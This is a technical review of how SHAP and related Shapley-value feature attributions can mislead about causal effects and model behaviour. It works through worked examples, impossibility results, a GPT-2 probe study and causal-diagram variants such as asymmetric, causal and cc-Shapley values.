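*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading. A high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast, so carbohydrates get a negative score, even though eating them before the test doesn't protect against diabetes. Scoring each feature alone would remove this error, but Martin and Haufe point out that it would also miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and the outcome is their product, neither feature alone predicts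 the outcome, but together they determine it.

### The four cases together

| Case | Feature | Score beside the second feature | Score alone | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted cause | Ice-cream sales | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Mediator | Fertiliser | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Duplicate | Temperature in Celsius | Any value | 2 | 2 |
| Suppressor | Engine microphone | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Including every available feature gives the right effect for ice cream but not for fertiliser or the engine microphone. Using one feature at a time gives the right effect for everything except ice cream.

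### High scores for dispensable features

In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) asked whether a high Shapley value at least identifies a feature that the model needs. They applied the Shapley formula to predictive performance instead of a single prediction, so the value of a feature set S, written v(S), is how well the best model using only those features predicts the outcome.

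In one example, three independent causes contribute equally to an outcome, along with random noise. A fourth variable depends on the same three causes and has its own noise. The outcome and the fourth variable are roughly like the harvests of two neighbouring fields with the same rain, sunshine and soil. The fourth variable gets the highest Shapley value, 0.255, against 0.165 for each cause. Yet the three causes explain 75% of the variance in the outcome with or without it. Dropping one of the causes instead lowers that figure to 62.5%.

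This happens because the Shapley formula averages over all subsets of the features. The neighbour's harvest is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome, but alone it explains 56% of the variance, while a single cause explains only 25%. It therefore adds a great deal to small subsets. Its contribution falls to zero once all three causes are present, but the average still includes what it added to the smaller subsets.

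In a second example, an indirect cause C affects the outcome only through two direct causes, A and B. The outcome mostly occurs when A and B match, so either one alone predicts it with 52.5% accuracy, barely better than chance. Together they reach 90%, and adding C does not improve on that. But C alone reaches 82%, and its Shapley value is 0.219, more than those of A and B combined (0.090 each).

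Ma and Tourani also prove that if one feature contains all the information another provides for predicting the outcome, but not the reverse, the first gets the higher value. Leaf area would therefore always outrank fertiliser, even though fertiliser is the one a farmer can buy. The two examples prove that mismatches can occur, but the paper does not establish how common they are in real data.

### Recoding the same information

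An analyst can change the scores without adding or removing any information. Suppose a model predicts a pump's risk from its inlet and outlet oil temperatures, as f = outlet − inlet. For a pump whose outlet is 10 °C above average and whose inlet is 4 °C above average, the outlet scores +10 and the inlet −4. If the analyst instead uses the inlet temperature and the rise (outlet − inlet) as features, the model f = rise makes the same predictions, but the rise scores +6 and the inlet 0.

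Ordinary data preparation can have a similar effect. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They then grouped ages into 5 or 10 ranges, retrained the model and compared how the features ranked for each person before and after. Age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. Where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. Part of this shift reflects lost information, because the retrained model can't use exact ages.

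Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found a smaller effect. He trained one model on an older census dataset and, without retraining it, grouped the input ages in six different ways. He also reran SHAP on unchanged inputs to measure how much its random sampling moved the scores. Age's score changed by more than this noise under all six groupings, typically by about 2 percentage points of predicted probability with the coarsest ranges. But for the typical person the three highest-ranked features stayed the same, and at most 5.8% of people received a different predicted class.

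The results are compatible because Hwang and colleagues emphasise the largest shifts in retrained models, while Patel reports typical shifts in a fixed one. Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping ages before they enter a fixed model gives the same scores as explaining that model with grouped ages in both the case and the baseline sample, so the scores change because the model receives different numbers.

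### Hydrogen from plastic waste

In *Interpretable Machine Learning of Hydrogen Production from Reactive Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, Truong and Trinh (2026) simulated how polyethylene, a common plastic, breaks down into hydrogen and other gases when heated with oxygen. They ran 48 simulations across eight temperatures and six amounts of oxygen, and used 45 for machine learning. The models forecast a running total of hydrogen 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) ahead. This total adds up the time each hydrogen molecule exists, in molecule-picoseconds.

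Truong and Trinh compared two sets of candidate features. Case A had 48, ten of which came from the record of hydrogen produced so far, and Case B had the other 38. An automatic procedure then reduced Case A to seven features and Case B to five. The table gives each feature's average absolute SHAP score, in the units of the forecast.

| Feature | Case A, with hydrogen history | Case B, without it |
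|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen produced so far | 21,002 | Excluded |
| Simulation time | 414 | 3,564 |
| Number of ethylene molecules | 75 | 8,337 |
| Potential energy | 25 | 10,620 |
| Number of methane molecules | 9.5 | Not selected |
| Bond energy | 8.5 | 19,555 |
| Angle energy | 1.9 | 5,629 |

Bond energy ranks sixth in Case A and first in Case B, where its score is about 2,300 times larger, although the simulated chemistry is the same. Some of the difference may come from the type of model, because the Case A scores are for a random forest and the Case B scores are for an XGBoost model, which is also tree-based.

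The models' accuracy depended on the hydrogen history. With the history, the random forest's error on unseen simulations was 93% lower than the error from simply forecasting no change in the total. Without it, no model beat this forecast, and the best one, a neural network, had a 26% larger error. Restoring the history reduced the error of the models that performed well by 93.3% to 98.3%.

This comparison, called an *ablation*, confirms that the history is informative. It doesn't make past hydrogen a useful way to produce more, since the future total largely consists of the hydrogen already counted. The Case B scores are poor evidence about what drives hydrogen production because they explain a model whose error on unseen simulations was nearly three times that of the simple forecast.

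The simulations provide better evidence, because Truong and Trinh set the temperature in each one. No hydrogen formed at 1,500 or 1,700 K, and the largest final total rose from 524 at 1,900 K to 151,612 at 2,900 K. Temperature was a candidate in both cases and has the clearest demonstrated effect of any variable, but it is missing from both final lists and therefore from the SHAP rankings. The amount of oxygen is missing too. A likely reason for temperature's absence is that the energies and molecule counts already carried much of the information about it, as leaf area did for fertiliser.

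Truong and Trinh caution that their scores describe associations learned by a model, not physical mechanisms, and that unobserved factors may produce those associations. They advise interpreting correlated features together. They ran each combination of temperature and oxygen only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

### Why accuracy can't settle the choice

The most accurate model does not necessarily give scores that reflect causal effects. For both ice cream and fertiliser, adding the second feature raises the explained share of the variance from 64% to 100%, but the larger model gives the correct total effect only for ice cream. Including the engine microphone also improves accuracy, although it has no effect on the voice. Accuracy can't be used to choose how to split credit between Celsius and Fahrenheit either, because many different splits are equally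 accurate.

Models that make the same individual predictions can still yield different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares such models and reports that, by one threshold, explanations differ substantially in 35.4% of comparisons.

An analyst who wants to estimate a causal effect has to choose the features from a causal diagram instead. Dillon and colleagues did this for advertising spend, using the same data as before. They predicted both advertising and renewal from the confounders in the diagram, then checked whether the unexplained part of advertising predicted the unexplained part of renewal. They correctly found no evidence of an effect.

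Even with a correct diagram, one model may not give the total effect of every feature. When the harvest model includes both fertiliser and leaf area, leaf area scores 2, its full effect, and fertiliser scores 0. When the model leaves out leaf area, fertiliser's score shows its full effect, but leaf area has no score. The farmer would need two models to learn both effects, so a single SHAP chart can't be read as a list of what each change would achieve.

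### Grouped features and several feature sets

Adding up the scores of related features and reporting them as a group is a partial remedy. The scores for the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns always total 2, however the model splits the credit. The scores for the two microphones add up to X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub>, which is the voice itself. Taking absolute values before adding would be misleading, because scores of 5 and −3 would total 8 instead of 2.

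A group score can't show which feature in the group to change. Temperature and ice cream together score 2, but only temperature affects electricity demand. Grouping also can't account for a variable that nobody measured. SHAP's software can display which features contain overlapping information about the outcome. In the subscription example, it showed that advertising overlapped with usage and upgrades, but it couldn't show the unrecorded product need behind the discounts.

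Reporting scores from several feature sets shows readers how much a result depends on the analyst's choice of features. Readers could easily have misread the hydrogen study if it had published only one of its two rankings. But a change in a score isn't enough to identify its cause, since the scores for ice cream and fertiliser both fall from 1.6 to 0 when the second feature enters the model, for opposite causal reasons. A score that stays the same in every model may still come from a confounder that none of the models includes.

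Omitted causes do not distort a feature's score when the feature is independent of them, because the extra term ρβ<sub>2</sub> is then zero. In the subscription simulation, the state of the regional economy was independent of the other causes of renewal, measured and unmeasured, and its SHAP scores tracked its true effect well. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon in ordinary data but that experiments can create it. If the company assigned discounts at random, the discount score would no longer include the effect of product need, provided the model left out anything the discounts themselves changed.

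## Whether attributions show what the model itself relies on

A score can mislead about the world and still describe the trained model correctly, as marginal SHAP did for the first pump factory. The narrower claim that scores show how a model responds to its inputs is easier to test, because anyone with access to the model can change an input and see what happens to the output.

### Equal scores, opposite slopes

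Four models each have one feature, x, with a baseline of x = 0 and a case to explain at x = 1. Because x is the only feature, its SHAP score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Model A is f = x. Model B rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75 and then falls with slope −2. Model C rises with slope 2 until x = 0.5 and then stays flat. Model D falls with slope −1 until x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 1.

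| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

A, B and C all get a score of 1, although a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output, lowers B's and doesn't change C's. D gets a score of 0 but is as sensitive to x near x = 1 as A is. The score compares the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1, so it doesn't measure the slope at x = 1.

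### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, proves that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline, which is SHAP's local accuracy. It is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the case) do not have both.

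The main theorem also requires the feature to be continuous and the baseline to include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be moderately rich, meaning that for any model in the class, it also contains models that behave the same way near the case and are piecewise linear farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't. The proofs cover only marginal SHAP, and the paper leaves the conditional version to future work.

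The proof shows how to construct a model that combines any chosen behaviour near the case with any chosen score. Suppose the output must equal 1 at x = 1 and fall there with slope −2. The score is 1 minus the output at the baseline, x = 0, so a model that outputs −4 at the baseline gives a score of 5, and one that outputs 6 gives a score of −5. The user's question is only about the model's behaviour near x = 1, so the model can have either value at x = 0.

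Bilodeau and colleagues use "random guessing" in a worst-case sense. Suppose a user must decide from the scores whether the model's output rises or falls near the case being explained. They rate a decision rule by its lowest chance of a right answer across all rising models and its lowest chance across all falling ones. A coin flip gets 50% on each, for a total of 100%, and they prove that no rule based on the scores can have a higher total. The obvious rule, that a positive score means rising, has a guaranteed success rate of zero, because some rising models give negative scores and some falling ones give positive scores. This limit on guarantees doesn't imply that the rule is wrong half the time on the models people actually train.

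The result covers three tasks. The first is telling whether the output responds at all to small changes in a feature. The second is *recourse*, or finding which way to move a feature to get a better prediction, as a rejected loan applicant might want to do. The third is detecting *spurious features*, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on a diagnostic X-ray.

Linear models are an exception because a user can recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its score by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. The sign of the score alone can still mislead.

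### How often the sign is wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the failures don't require unusual models. They consider curves of the form f = ax<sup>n</sup> − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. With n = 2, a case at x = 1 and a baseline whose values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the slope at the case is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.4a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. For such curves in general, they show that the signs differ in at least a quarter of cases.

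They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections, ten networks for each. For a sample of cases, they moved one feature up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They checked whether the scores could predict both which direction gave higher outputs and whether the output varied unusually much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better, which makes sense because both tasks concern small changes. No method did well on images. The image results are weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because the software approximated its scores by blocking out groups of pixels, while the test changed single pixels.

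### Features that cannot change the decision

A separate line of work uses logic to define what a prediction depends on. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their values in a given case guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any one member were removed, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

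Their example is a classifier with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all four features are 0, so the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Changing any one of the other three flips the output. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0.17 and each of the others −0.12, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute terms.

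Feature 1 gets a score of 0.17 because its value can decide the output for other inputs. Of the 16 possible inputs, three give an output of 1, and all three have feature 1 at 0. Learning only that feature 1 is 0 therefore raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features to find out how common such cases are. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the highest score for at least one input. These percentages overstate how often a user would meet the problem, since a function counts if it fails on just one of its 16 inputs. Across the roughly 1.05 million combinations of function and input, they report 105,184 occurrences of the first problem, about one in ten, and 1,664 of the second. The count also weights every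 function equally, whereas training produces some functions more often than others.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in functions with any number of binary variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that the problem is less severe on a dataset called parity5+5, where the only irrelevant feature scores below several relevant ones.

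### From yes-or-no classifiers to smooth models

One objection to these examples is that they treat class labels as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond with models that predict quantities. In a simple version, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. When x<sub>1</sub> = 1, the output is 1 whatever x<sub>2</sub> is. When x<sub>1</sub> = 0, the output is −5 if x<sub>2</sub> = 0 and 3 if x<sub>2</sub> = 1. For the case x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> = 1, the expected output is 0 with nothing known, 1 with x<sub>1</sub> known, 2 with x<sub>2</sub> known and 1 with both known. The scores are

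φ<sub>1</sub> = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 2) = 0

φ<sub>2</sub> = ½(2 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 1.

In this case, SHAP gives all the credit to the feature that can't change the output and none to the one that determines it. Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP wouldn't help, because they give the same values when features are independent.

Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples among continuous models, including *Lipschitz-continuous* ones, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They also argue that examples exist among models that are differentiable any number of times, so smoothness alone doesn't rule out such examples. In these settings, a change in output counts only if it exceeds a chosen tolerance. But the results show only that such models can be constructed, with uniformly distributed, independent inputs. They don't establish how often trained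 models behave this way. Relevance is also more sensitive to small changes in the input here. In the continuous example, x<sub>2</sub> has no effect when x<sub>1</sub> is exactly 1, but it can have a slight effect when x<sub>1</sub> is 0.99.

Researchers in the same line of work later traced the fault to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, every set containing x<sub>1</sub> is sufficient, so x<sub>1</sub> scores 1 and x<sub>2</sub> scores 0. Irrelevant features always score 0 under this rule. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call the resulting values corrected SHAP scores.

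The correction has drawbacks. Proving sufficiency for a large model can take too long, so the 2025 prototype checks it only on a sample of inputs and can miss exceptions outside that sample. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the new scores are never negative and don't indicate whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Calling the scores "corrected" also assumes that they should measure sufficiency. SHAP was designed to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and it does so in all of these examples. The counterexamples refute the common inferences that a high score means a feature matters for this decision and that a zero score means it doesn't.

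### A test inside a language model

Researchers have also tested SHAP on quantities inside a neural network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and many respond to one recognisable theme, which makes them easier to interpret than single neurons.

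In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained two *probes*, small models that predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The probes' inputs were a dictionary of 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. SHAP then scored how much each feature contributed to each probe's output.

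To measure causal effects, the researchers changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They either set the feature to zero (*ablation*) or added to it (*steering*). The main test steered 116 features. The table shows rank correlations for the neural-network probe, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Gradient × input multiplies the slope at the case by the feature's distance from the baseline.

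| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and gradient × input | 0.80 |
| SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| SHAP and gradient × input | 0.42 |
| SHAP and the size of the measured effect | 0.28 |
| SHAP and the direction of the measured effect | −0.16 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed corrected for running many tests, since some would look significant by chance. After the correction, four of eight associations remained significant for the linear probe and two of seven for the neural network. The four amount to only two separate findings, because three of them come from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which give identical scores for a linear probe. SHAP's association with the size of the effect remained significant for both probes, but its association with direction did not for either.

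They also repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 associations remained statistically significant, but samples of 20 are too small to detect modest correlations reliably. For the linear probe, the correlation between SHAP and effect size averaged 0.26 across the draws, the same as in the full test, which suggests a weak but real relationship.

In a sentence-by-sentence comparison using ablation, each sentence's SHAP scores for its active features correlated with the size of the effect at 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural network, and with its direction at 0.14 and 0.09. Scores averaged over many sentences did worse on direction, at −0.31 and −0.44, so averaging had removed information about the direction of a feature's effect in a particular sentence.

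In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a sentiment word, a feature whose activity had changed scored higher than a randomly chosen comparison feature about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this happened 52% of the time, barely above chance, even though GPT-2's word preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions.

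SHAP explained the probes, but the interventions tested GPT-2. A probe can use a feature associated with positive reviews even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word, much as the pump model used temperature to predict failures caused by wear. The weak correlations could therefore arise even if SHAP described the probes correctly. They are still evidence against using SHAP scores to find what GPT-2 relies on, though only for one small model, one layer and one task.

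### Why agreement among methods proves little

A ranking shared by several attribution methods is not necessarily reliable. In the GPT-2 test, the methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects. Some agreement was likely because they all explained the same probe and compared each sentence with a baseline drawn from the same 100 training examples. For the linear probe, their formulas all reduce to the coefficient times the distance from the baseline mean, so they had to agree perfectly.

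The models constructed in the impossibility proof are sums of one-feature functions, and all complete and linear methods must give the same scores for such models. SHAP and integrated gradients would therefore agree exactly on models A and B, but a user who took their scores of 1 to mean a rising output would be wrong about B. Agreement is useful for catching programming errors, and it is stronger evidence when the methods rest on different assumptions. Even then, agreement among methods that all explain a probe doesn't show that the language model uses the same features.

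### Evaluating the model directly

Even where attributions fail in these ways, a user with a specific question about a model can often answer it by running the model on altered inputs. Outputs at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are enough to tell all four models in the first table apart near the case being explained. For the four-feature classifier, flipping one feature at a time takes four runs and shows that feature 1 is the only one whose flip leaves the output unchanged.

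Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach when the model is Lipschitz-continuous and the user wants to know whether a feature is spurious. The user samples values near the case and checks whether the output changes. The test never reports a response when there is none, and the chance of missing a real one shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark. If changing those features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, the test detects this over 90% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method would not work for a whole image. The user must also decide how far to move each feature and what to hold fixed, and some altered inputs may combine values that never occur together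 in reality.

Marginal SHAP correctly measures something narrower, a feature's influence on the model's output. For models A and B, the score of 1 is exactly how much the output changes when x goes from 0 to 1. If a model with many features is a sum of one-feature functions, each score is the feature's own function at the case minus that function's average over the baseline. This is the average change in output when the case's value replaces a baseline value. The pump engineer can use it to compare a hot reading with the fleet, but not to find out what another degree would do.

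Even this narrower answer is hard to use when features interact. In the model with outputs of −5, 3 and 1, the score of 1 for x<sub>2</sub> averages a gain of 2 when x<sub>1</sub> is unknown and a gain of 0 when it is known. A reader who sees only the score can't recover either number. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, described the general problem in a 2023 blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg. SHAP provably works correctly for models without interactions, but people can already understand those models by plotting each feature's function. Explaining a model with interactions faithfully requires extra terms for the groups of features that interact, and there are quickly too many possible groups for anyone to read through the terms.

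## Attributions that build in a causal diagram

A trained model and its data don't show which variables cause which, so several researchers have changed the Shapley calculation to use a causal diagram supplied by the analyst. The diagram can give the value function the same kind of knowledge that helped in the pump example, where the adjustment formula gave the right effect of heat on failure once an analyst had recorded wear and stated its causal role. Rozenfeld argues that leaving the diagram out replaces explicit causal assumptions with implicit ones, and Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) use the same argument in *Shapley Flow* for stating the assumptions openly.

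### One prediction, three diagrams

Suppose a model trained to predict harvest from fertiliser A and leaf area M ends up as f = M, which does not depend on fertiliser. Both variables have mean 0. We want to explain the prediction for a plant with A = M = 1, which is 1. In the data, plants with A = 1 have an average leaf area of 1.

Fertiliser may cause this pattern by making plants grow more leaves, with each unit of fertiliser adding one unit of leaves, plus random variation. Growers may instead give more fertiliser to leafier plants. Or diligent growers may both fertilise and water more, making diligence a common cause. If the variables are normally distributed, all three explanations can produce exactly the same data, and therefore the same model.

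*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) compares attribution methods on pairs of features like this one. Each cell below gives the score for fertiliser, then the score for leaf area.

| Diagram | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser → leaf area | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Leaf area → fertiliser | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Common cause of both | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |

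The marginal and conditional SHAP scores don't change from row to row because neither method uses the diagram. The model, the data and the prediction are also the same in every row, so the asymmetric and causal scores change only because the analyst drew different arrows.

### Causes before effects

Instead of averaging over every order of the features, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects:

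φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>π</sub> w(π) [ v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) ],

where π is an order and w(π) is its weight. The weight is zero if an effect precedes its cause, and all the remaining orders share the weight equally. The value function v is the conditional one.

If fertiliser increases leaf area, the only order that remains is A before M. Learning that A = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and learning M then leaves it unchanged, so fertiliser gets all the credit. This score has a causal meaning because nothing else in the diagram affects fertiliser, and therefore observing A = 1 and setting A = 1 have the same consequences for leaf area.

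The method gives up symmetry, but the scores still add up to the prediction. It also works when the causal order is only partly known. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census records, and required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses.

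When two features share a hidden cause, neither comes first in the causal order, so the method falls back on conditional SHAP. In the table's last row, this gives fertiliser half the credit for leaf growth it didn't cause. Heskes and colleagues also found that the scores can change when the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength, which represents no causal effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. Each feature scores ¼ when the output is 1, but with such an arrow between them, the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½.

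### Setting features instead of observing them

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ].

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression to justify marginal SHAP, but their intervention changes only the numbers entered into the model. Here the intervention changes the real variables, and its effects spread to other features along the diagram's arrows.

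If fertiliser grows leaves, setting A = 1 raises the expected leaf area to 1, so v is 0 when neither feature is set and 1 otherwise. Whichever feature comes first gets the full credit of 1, so each feature averages 1/2 over the two orders. If leaf area determines fertiliser, setting A leaves M at its average of 0, and fertiliser gets no credit.

Each score also splits into two parts. The *direct* part is the change in the output when the feature takes its value and the features still unknown keep their previous distribution. The *indirect* part is the further change when the distribution of those unknown features shifts in response. Fertiliser's half is all indirect because the model ignores fertiliser (A), while leaf area's half is all direct. Marginal SHAP has no indirect part, so it gives fertiliser zero in every row.

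The user doesn't need a complete causal diagram. In *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, the user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether hidden common causes explain the correlations within each group. That statement can matter a great deal because it determines whether setting one feature in a group changes the others.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with one in December 2012, both at about 13 °C and with similar predicted rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal version also attributed part of them to the season, which reflects that 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. This explanation seems more sensible, but there was no known right answer to check it against.

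### Credit for arrows

Fertiliser's causal score falls from 1 to ½ when leaf area is also included as a variable, because the two share credit even though leaf area is an effect of fertiliser. *Shapley Flow* avoids this by assigning credit to the arrows in the causal diagram instead of the variables.

The method treats each arrow as a channel that passes a cause's current value to its effect. All the variables start at baseline values, and the algorithm opens the channels one after another, following each path through to the prediction. It credits any change in the output to every arrow on that path, then averages the credits over the possible orders. In the chain fertiliser → leaf area → prediction, the change of 1 passes along both arrows, so each gets a credit of 1. A reader can see that fertiliser affects the prediction only through leaf area, and neither variable loses credit to the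 other.

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models whose direct and indirect effects they could calculate. It recovered both without error. Marginal SHAP recovered only the direct effects, and the asymmetric version got both wrong. The test checked only the arithmetic, because the right answers came from the same diagrams that the method used.

Wang and colleagues also explained a model that predicted survival from the health records of 9,932 people. For one person, conditional SHAP gave age a score of −0.26, as if being older were protective, although older people in the data died sooner. Shapley Flow showed age raising the predicted risk, partly through blood pressure. Wang and colleagues based the causal diagram on what they call their limited understanding of the variables, and they describe it as an oversimplification. The method needs a complete diagram, which is available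 in few fields.

### Effects on the prediction and effects on the outcome

All of these methods explain a model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the output with the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ].

They call the results *do-Shapley values* and prove that no other measure meets their four requirements. One is that a variable must score zero if it has no effect on the outcome no matter what else is held fixed.

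This replacement changes the result in the first pump factory, where wear causes both heat and failure. Even with the correct diagram, the causal Shapley value of a hot pump's temperature is 22 percentage points, because heating a pump changes the temperature reading, which changes the model's prediction. The do-Shapley value is 0, because heating a sound pump doesn't break it.

The effect on the prediction can stand in for the effect on the outcome under three conditions:

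- The model gives the true expected outcome for every combination of features.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- No unrecorded variable influences both the outcome and a feature.

Then, once all the features are fixed, the expected outcome is the same whether somebody set them or only observed them. So f(x) equals E[Y | do(x)], and the two value functions agree. This equality doesn't hold for the pump model, because nobody records wear, or for a model that predicts a disease from its symptoms, because the disease causes the symptoms.

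Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simpler score, the average change in the prediction when one feature switches between 0 and 1 and the others stay fixed. They prove that this score is non-zero for the direct causes of the outcome and zero for all other features, provided the model is exact, no variables are hidden and no feature is an effect of the outcome. The proof also assumes that every independence in the data reflects the diagram, so two effects never cancel by chance.

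In their simulations, the features with non-zero scores matched the direct causes more than 90% of the time when nothing was hidden, but only about 70% of the time when six direct causes were missing and no feature was connected to them. The match rate was higher in milder cases of hidden causes, but there the researchers counted a *proxy*, a feature that a hidden cause produces, as a correct answer. By that standard, the pump's temperature would count as correct. The standard may be good enough for checking whether a model relies on sensible information, but not for deciding whether to buy cooling jackets.

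### Breakfast before a blood test

Martin and Haufe designed *cc-Shapley* ("causal context") to remove collider errors, such as the negative score for carbohydrates in their diabetes example. Their simulation of that example uses

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where G is the glucose reading, C is the carbohydrate intake, and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for everyone else. Intake averages 60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

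The new score treats the feature under study differently from the others, which form its context. The analyst observes the feature but sets the context:

E[ Y | x<sub>i</sub>, do(x<sub>S</sub>) ] − E[ Y | do(x<sub>S</sub>) ],

averaged over all contexts S with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose level by intervention cuts it off from its causes, so it no longer links breakfast to diabetes.

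Suppose a patient has an intake of 100 and a reading of 140. The reading alone implies a 61% chance of diabetes, but the chance drops to 2% once the doctor also knows about the large breakfast. The simulation's equations give the following scores in percentage points, assuming an ideal model for any method that needs one.

| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | −30 | +17 |
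| Causal Shapley | −35 | +23 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | −13 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +17 |

Causal Shapley values still contain the error because both features affect the model's output. The do-Shapley values are zero because neither feature causes diabetes. This is correct but doesn't help someone asking which measurement is informative. Asymmetric Shapley values also give carbohydrates zero. Martin and Haufe object that this method treats intermediate variables inconsistently, since a feature can keep its credit when it acts on the outcome through another variable but lose all of it when the arrows are reversed.

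With cc-Shapley, the scores no longer have to add up to the prediction. This patient's scores total +17, although the chance of diabetes fell by 13 points, from 15% to 2%.

Martin and Haufe then generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and examined how a second feature changed the apparent importance of the first. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the first feature's coefficient far from the value it had when that feature was considered alone, but setting the second feature by intervention did not change the coefficient. In a simulation where a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective, but cc-Shapley values did not.

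The real-data example for cc-Shapley used measurements of eight proteins, along with a published causal diagram, to predict the level of one of them, PKA. Another, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA when considered alone. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or negative role, while cc-Shapley kept its role positive. cc-Shapley should produce this result if the diagram is right, but the result is not an independent test of what PKC does.

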